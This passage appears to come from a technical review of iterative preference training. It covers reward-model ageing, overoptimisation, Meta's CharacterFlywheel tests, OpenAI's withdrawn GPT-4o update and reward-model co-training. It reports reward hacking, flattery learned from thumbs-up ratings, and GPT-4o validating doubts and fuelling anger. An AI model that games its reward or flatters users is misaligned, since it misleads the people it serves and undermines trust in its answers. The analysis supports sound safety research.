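Over five rounds with the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the reward at a given KL divergence kept rising, though by less each time. In side-by-side comparisons with the Mixtral model, the average preference scores for the five rounds were 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17, where "slightly better" counts as 0.5. The policies therefore stopped improving in these comparisons after round three, while the reward was still rising. Ramé and colleagues never retrained the reward model, and they warn that it reflects human preferences well only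 near the SFT model.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting from the SFT model was the safest option and continuing from the last policy was the worst. When they continued from the last policy, it overoptimised in round two, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. When they sampled comparisons the same way but restarted from the SFT model, results improved every round, so the sampled data alone can't explain the failure.

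A better reward model couldn't repair these policies because long optimisation had made their answers too uniform. PPO learns from differences in reward among the answers it samples. If a good answer has a probability of one in a million, training will almost never sample it, even if the new reward model would score it highly. The new preference pairs are also less informative when the policy writes nearly the same answer twice.

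Interpolation improved steadily on average but did not catch up with restarting, and it did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. It did much better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match or overtake restarting after more rounds, but they did not test this.

That suggestion is reasonable because restarting limits how much a policy can improve. The policy loses what it learned in the previous round and has to relearn it within the same 6,000 steps. Only the reward model improves from round to round. If the SFT model rarely writes a certain kind of good answer, each new policy has to discover it again. A developer can avoid some of this loss by adding the best answers from earlier rounds to the SFT data, as Meta did for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Wolf and colleagues kept the same SFT model throughout, so their restart was stricter than Meta's.

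Gao and colleagues' untested formula for repeated rounds assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, which was the option that did worst here. But the formula concerns short steps, and the researchers here trained each policy far past the point where its gold score peaked. The failure therefore shows the danger of continuing from an overoptimised policy. Continuing might have worked much better if they had stopped each round near its peak, and they recommend early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart.

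### Merging checkpoints into the reference model

In DPO, rounds also pass on a reference model. *TPMM-DPO* presents a way to build it from the policies of all earlier rounds, including the SFT model:

θ_ref = α₀θ₀ + α₁θ₁ + … + αₖθₖ

The weights α are positive and add up to one. The researchers froze the old policies and trained only α, so that the merged model gave chosen answers a higher probability than rejected ones. They added a reward for spreading the weight across checkpoints, because otherwise nearly all of it went to one.

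They ran three rounds with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The first used human comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. For the later rounds, the current policy wrote new answers and UltraRM-13B, which never changed, ranked them. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a certain share of pairs to imitate labelling errors. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with GPT-4.1 nano as judge:

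| Swapped pairs | Previous policy as reference, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Merged reference, rounds 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 / 62.0 / 63.9 | 66.1 / 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 / 61.5 / 59.7 | 62.9 / 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 / 55.4 / 53.2 | 57.4 / 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 / 50.1 / 49.0 | 51.3 / 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 / 46.7 / 42.8 | 48.5 / 46.4 |

(Round one is the same for both methods, because the SFT model is the only checkpoint available.)

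Ordinary iterative DPO improved in all three rounds when no pairs were swapped. It declined in round three only with wrong labels, so a moving reference doesn't necessarily cause a decline by itself. Wrong labels do lasting harm with a moving reference because early mistakes stay in the policy.

Merging can't recover information that the labels don't contain. When half the pairs are swapped, the labels don't indicate which answer is better, and both methods stay near 50%. When 70% are swapped, the labels mostly favour the worse answer, and both methods get worse with training. The merged reference declines less, perhaps because it stays closer to the SFT model.

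With 10% of pairs swapped, a plain average of the checkpoints reached a win rate of 63.7% in round three, compared with 59.7% for the ordinary reference and 68.4% for the learned weights. The advantage of learning the weights may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers tried six strengths for the spreading term and reported the best. The other five gave win rates from 63.0% to 67.1%. A developer who wants a simple safeguard could get a good part of the benefit from the plain average.

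Merging the reference also changes the model from which DPO measures the policy's movement, whereas interpolation changes the policy's starting parameters. Neither method restores variety to a policy that has already become too uniform.

### Updating a reward model without new labels

In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025), Min, Huang and colleagues compared a fixed reward model with an updated one in a commercial setting. They trained a 21-billion-parameter language model to suggest follow-up questions that users of Baidu's AI assistant could click. A click model trained on 14 days of logs took the place of the reward model, predicting the probability of a click on each suggestion. DPO on pairs built from these predictions raised the click rate by 60%, while DPO on pairs built directly from clicks lowered it by 1.4%.

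They then ran repeated rounds of DPO. On the main task, the click rate started 63.05% above the SFT model's. It rose to 70.50% above when they updated the click model every round, but only to 64.08% above with a fixed click model. Relative to the starting click rate, these are increases of 4.6% and 0.6%. Progress stopped after about three rounds, and on a second task the click rate then fell slightly.

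These figures look like strong support for fresh feedback, but the updated click model had no new clicks to learn from. Min and colleagues retrained it on the old logs with a weight for each list of suggestions Y:

w(Y) = π_current(Y | x) / π_original(Y | x), limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε

The weight gives more influence to old lists that the current policy would still be likely to write. With ε set to an illustrative 0.2, a list that has become ten times more likely gets a weight of 1.2, and one that has become ten times less likely gets 0.8. The limit keeps a few lists from dominating training, but the most important lists then count only one and a half times as much as the least important ones.

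It is surprising that such a mild change matters so much. Retraining by itself may have helped, because each new click model makes somewhat different random errors, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same ones. Retraining the click model every round without the weights would test this, but Min and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also don't say whether the figures for each round come from real users or from predicted clicks. The study suggests that updating a reward model can be worthwhile even without new labels, but it doesn't measure how much new labels add.

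### From small simulations to large models and human labels

These experiments are small largely because they take so much computing time. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on an A100 processor to run one seed of one configuration, plus 18 hours of scoring with the gold model. Eight seeds therefore take nearly 18 days of computing, even though the policy is only about a thousandth the size of the largest Llama 3 model.

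The ranking of ways to combine reward models is the result least likely to carry over, because it changed between 70 and 160 million parameters. The benefit of a safeguard can also depend on policy size. In single-round experiments on summaries, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of 28.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 78.5% with a method designed to prevent reward hacking. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rates were 87.3% and 89.0%. The larger test used a single seed and a different model to supply the labels, so policy size may not be the only reason the advantage nearly disappeared.

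In the same experiments, the protective method's win rate varied widely with the simulated judge. The same trained models scored 60.0% with one judge, 78.5% with another and 43.7% with a third. The two judges that rated all five methods ranked them in the same order, which suggests that simulations are more reliable for finding which method is better than for measuring by how much.

The gold model may also be least reliable on the answers behind Wolf and colleagues' main results. It was trained on comparisons of fairly normal answers, while a policy at a KL divergence of 200 can produce very strange ones. Annotators might score those answers lower than the gold model does, or rank them differently.

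Human labels also contain errors that a gold model's consistent choices leave out. Ramé and colleagues cite a 72.6% agreement rate between annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. If each comparison had one right answer and annotators made independent mistakes, about 16% of the labels would be wrong. In the *TPMM-DPO* experiments, ordinary iterative DPO declined in round three whether 10% or 30% of the pairs had their preferred and rejected responses swapped. The 16% estimate is rough because real disagreement is partly a matter of taste, but it suggests that simulations with perfect labels understate the risk of building each round on the last.

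## 2024 to 2026: repeated rounds in deployed products

Meta ran the cycle for its AI characters with human annotators and real users. *CharacterFlywheel*, by Nie and colleagues, is the fullest public record of repeated rounds in a deployed product. It covers 15 versions of the model, from March 2024 to March 2025. Meta developed the first seven mainly through in-house testing, opened the product to the public in July 2024, and then deployed eight more.

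### From user traffic to the next version

After the launch, a new version took seven steps:

1. Gather conversations with the current model from testers and users, remove unsafe or private material, and thin out near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample.
2. Have annotators compare two answers and pick the more engaging one. Some annotators read existing conversations (static data). Others chat with a character themselves and judge its replies as they go (interactive data).
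3. Train new reward models, starting from Llama 3.1 70B, on all the comparisons collected so far.
4. Run SFT on a mixture of data that includes rejection-sampled answers to recent user prompts, provided their scores pass a threshold.
5. Run DPO on a small set of preference pairs.
6. Run online reinforcement learning against the reward model.
7. Test the result offline, then run an A/B test. About 10% of eligible users get the new model for a week, while another 10% keep the current one.

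SFT starts from Llama 3.1 70B, so progress carries over between rounds mainly through the data and the reward models. Restarting the policy was also the safest choice in Wolf and colleagues' simulated rounds. DPO has a smaller role here than it had for Llama 3. Meta uses it to fix urgent safety and style problems, with end-of-turn tokens masked, and relies mainly on online reinforcement learning to improve engagement.

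### How quickly the reward models aged

Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. Each cell gives the share of annotators' choices that the reward model predicted correctly, first for static and then for interactive data. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Reward model's latest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
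|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The September model was right 72.5% of the time on its own static batch but only 56% to 58% of the time on the next three. On later interactive data, it did no better than guessing. Adding a new batch to the training data restored accuracy on that batch and barely reduced it on the older ones. Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant, so that old and new labels didn't contradict each other.

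However, the September model does about equally badly on October's and December's data. If accuracy fell because the policy was slowly drifting away, the model should do worse on December's, so gradual drift doesn't seem to be the cause. The extra month of data also didn't help the October model on November's static batch, where it scored 55.7% and the September model scored 55.8%. Each batch seems to have its own peculiarities, which might come from new features, different conversations or changes in the questions put to annotators, as well as from the new policy's answers.

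A separate experiment also gives reason to doubt the high scores. Three annotators judged each pair of answers from user traffic, and reward models trained on these judgments matched a randomly chosen annotator only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 59% for an untrained baseline. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to about 71%. Scores of 72% to 75% on ordinary static batches are surprisingly high by comparison. The pairs in those batches may have been easier, or the reward models may have trained on some of the test pairs. Nie and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test pairs separate in the batch experiment. If they didn't, the table overstates both the drop on new batches and the recovery after retraining, although the near-chance scores on unseen interactive data would still be valid.

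### Eight A/B tests

Meta used two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in the test on which a user was active, so someone active on two days out of seven counts as 2/7. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. The table shows the percentage change in each, along with how often the reward model preferred the new version's answers to the old version's:

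| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38* | +3.5* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7 | +1.4* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1 | +3.8 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5 | +18.2 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05* | −2.9 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1 | +19.4 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8 | +11.2 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41* | +5.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

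(An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.)

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their figures show that six did, since breadth fell slightly with version 8 and depth fell with version 12. That is still a good record, and randomised tests with real users are much stronger evidence than a benchmark judged by another language model.

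Preference tuning doesn't account for all of the improvement. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which produced that version's entire 1.7% gain in breadth over a text-only model. In version 10, the model began to add pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of that version's improvement. Each test also lasted only a week, so some of the gains could come from users' curiosity about a character that suddenly behaves differently.

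Depth can also fall when nobody is using the product less, because it is an average over active users only. If 100 users send 20 messages each and a better model attracts 50 more who send 5 each, depth falls from 20 to 15. Breadth and depth therefore need to be read together.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 had the highest reward-model win rate on user traffic but the worst result with users. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy into giving answers that the reward model could no longer judge reliably, a problem known as overoptimisation.

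The win rate on internal traffic showed a problem before the A/B test did. It fell to 43.7%, so by that measure the new version was worse than the old one. Nie and colleagues say in one place that the two win rates come from different conversations, and in another that they come from reward models trained on different data. Either way, a real improvement in the answers should have raised both.

Meta then set limits for later versions. The win rate under the reward model should ideally be about 60% and stay below 65%, and a wide gap between the user and internal figures is a warning sign. The cap follows from Gao and colleagues' curves, in which the proxy score keeps rising after true quality has peaked.

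The evidence for setting the ceiling at 65% is weak. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user traffic and were among the most successful. Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limits, which is true of version 14 only if they were using their second reward model. That model takes both answers as input together, and it put version 14 at 64.0% and version 12 at 66.8%. The gap between the two traffic sources distinguishes version 12, the one that failed, more clearly. Its gap was 27 points, and no other version's was more than 11. But with only one failure, many different rules would fit equally well.

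A reward model's scores can overstate progress long before anything visibly fails. In six comparisons of consecutive versions before the launch, the newer version's average win rate was 56.3% according to the reward model and 51.3% according to human annotators. The margin over 50% was therefore about a fifth as large with human annotators as with the reward model. Some of this gap is expected, because inconsistent human choices pull any win rate towards 50%.

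Nie and colleagues also tried reward signals taken from users' behaviour. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. These predictions were easy to exploit. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and goodbyes are common, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to reward flattery. It also undervalues clarifying questions, which users seldom rate. Meta cited these problems and the failure of version 12 when it restricted such signals to choosing answers in rejection sampling. The wording suggests that version 12 was trained directly on them, though Nie and colleagues don't say so.

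They also link the failure to a surge in emoji, but the table in their appendix shows that the share of answers with emoji fell from 20.2% for version 10 to 16.7% for version 12.

### Fresh prompts and a different algorithm

One of Meta's tests isolates the effect of fresh prompts better than comparing whole versions does. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models from the same checkpoint, one with prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained with fresh prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

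A prompt here is a whole conversation up to the user's last message, so it contains many replies from an earlier model, and the policy imitates them. In another experiment, the researchers hid all emoji from the reward model so that they could not affect the reward. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Old conversations can therefore bring back an old style even when that style doesn't affect the reward. The fresh-prompt test did not measure the effect of fresh labels, but it shows that prompts go out of date as well as comparisons.

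Meta also changed its reinforcement-learning algorithm. It began with online DPO and moved to a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the reward rᵢ of each answer is compared with the rest of the group:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four answers have rewards of 3.0, 2.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Their advantages are 1.07, 0.92, −0.84 and −1.15, so the policy learns from all four. If online DPO pairs the best answer with the worst, it ignores the two in between, including one nearly as good as the best. In an A/B test with the same starting checkpoint and data, GRPO raised breadth by 1.52% over online DPO. Nie and colleagues caution that other choices can matter more than the loss, and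 the depth gain from fresh prompts supports this.

The choice among fresh prompts also mattered. A common rule is to train on the prompts where the model's answers get the lowest average scores. At Meta, this rule picked four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because the reward model gave lower scores to long conversations regardless of quality. This can happen because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. Meta switched to prompts whose answers vary most in score, which avoids the problem because scores of 1, 2 and 3 have the same variance as scores of 11, 12 and 13. However, the threshold in Meta's rejection sampling still compares raw scores across prompts.

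### What engagement leaves out

Other abilities suffered. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general chat model of the same size. Later versions recovered to between 55% and 59%. The repeated rounds didn't steadily erode math ability, since version 2 had scored only 35.4%, although newer base models may account for part of the rise. But on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, scores fell from 70.0% for version 8 to 55.8% for version 14, compared with 86.0% for the general model. The SFT and DPO data included Llama 3.1's own training examples to protect such scores, but for programming they evidently weren't enough. A developer could reasonably accept this in a product for casual chat.

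A more serious limitation is that engagement doesn't measure whether users benefit. A character that comforts someone may bring them back the next day, but so may one that makes them reluctant to talk to anyone else, and both would raise breadth and depth. Meta also tracked safety, false refusals and instruction following, where the violation rate fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. These measures don't show whether people were better off for using the product either.

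### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

A few weeks after version 15, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users had liked the update in testing, but OpenAI had to begin withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, as well as flattering them.

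OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Each involved new post-training, which OpenAI describes as SFT on a pre-trained model followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. It doesn't say how often it retrains its reward models. For the April update, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed its use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

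A small change in weights can be enough for that. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the signal from user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9 (invented values):

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.525 |
| 0.40 | 0.560 | 0.600 |

Neither signal has changed, yet at a weight of 0.40 the policy learns to flatter.

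The offline tests generally looked good, and users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' reaction over the testers' impressions, which it has since called the wrong decision. In its first statement, reproduced on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had already blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

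Meta's A/B test revealed the problem with version 12 because users' responses didn't match the reward model's scores. OpenAI's test couldn't reveal its model's problem this way, because users' ratings were part of the cause. Retraining a reward model on new ratings wouldn't have helped either, because users approved of the flawed behavior, just as annotators rewarded copying in Ziegler and colleagues' study.

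Most of OpenAI's remedies are therefore outside the training loop. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an opt-in trial phase, and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

### One preference stage, or many?

CharacterFlywheel gives the clearest recent account of repeated rounds with a new reward model in each. Published recipes for general-purpose models often have a single preference stage. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (November 2024), uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer against a known solution or a rule. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about small-scale training, presents the same order.

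A single pass makes more sense in such a recipe than it did for Llama 2, because whether a mathematics answer is correct doesn't depend on which model is being trained. The policy still generates fresh answers throughout reinforcement learning, and the program can label all of them with very little compute. The staleness problem remains for advice, conversation and creative writing, where no program can determine which answer is better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes GRPO as a standard part of post-training and lists checking programs, language-model judges and preference reward models as sources for its rewards.

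Large developers' unpublished practices may be closer to Meta's. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that developers of production systems rarely stop after one pass and keep updating their preference data and reward models. OpenAI's five updates in a year fit this description, but they don't confirm that the company also updated its reward models.

### Updating the reward model during training

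Some developers now update the reward model during a round instead of waiting for the round to end. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that judges its own responses on tasks without a checkable answer. Kimi K2 writes several responses and ranks them in pairs against written criteria, some of which are meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot first trains the model to judge during SFT, using public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it keeps updating the judge with the policy's latest answers to problems that a program can check.

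The judge is therefore updated along with the policy, but its new information concerns mathematics, code and similar tasks. Moonshot argues that better judgment on these tasks carries over to subjective ones. That is plausible for errors of logic or fact. It is less obvious why checking proofs would help a model detect repetition in its stories, a problem that new human comparisons would address directly.

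*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates two policy updates with one reward-model update per round, and trains the reward model partly on comparisons between answers from different stages of the policy. These comparisons need no annotators, but they rely on the newer policy being better. If an update has taught the policy to exploit the reward model, the new comparisons could reinforce the mistake.

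Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, ran the most direct test of updating a reward model against leaving it alone. They trained two small models on mathematics with GRPO. The reward model read the problem, a reference solution and the policy's answer, and estimated whether the answer was correct. In the version they call Cooper, every training step also updated the reward model on new pairs:

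1. From the policy's 16 answers to a problem, pick one that a checking program accepts.
2. Have a language model rewrite it so that it reaches a wrong result, and confirm with the program that the result is wrong.
3. Train the reward model to score the correct answer above the altered one, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

The program suits the first step because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it recognised only 63% of all correct answers, mostly because it couldn't parse unusual formats. The reward model can give credit for correct answers in those formats.

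| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B, average accuracy | Llama 3.2 1B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Checking program only | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(These are averages of the five test scores that Hong and colleagues list. They themselves give 38.9% for Qwen with the fixed reward model, which doesn't match those scores.)

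With the fixed reward model, both policies ended up far worse than before training. Qwen's training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 at around step 120, just as its accuracy on a held-out mathematics test collapsed. With updates to the reward model, the reward stayed at about 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

Frequent updates can thus prevent a severe failure, at least where correct labels are available automatically. But the gain over using the checking program alone was only about half a point. During reinforcement learning, the updated reward model was also trained on the program's judgments, while the fixed one was not, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of updating from the benefit of extra information. The experiment involved no human preferences, and its largest policy had 1.5 billion parameters.

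The fixed reward model was right 89.4% of the time on VerifyBench, a fixed set of answers to check, yet the policy learned to exploit it. The updated reward model stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. With scores this close, a developer could not tell from a fixed test set which reward model would fail, and would have to test each reward model on the current policy's answers, as Meta did with each new batch.
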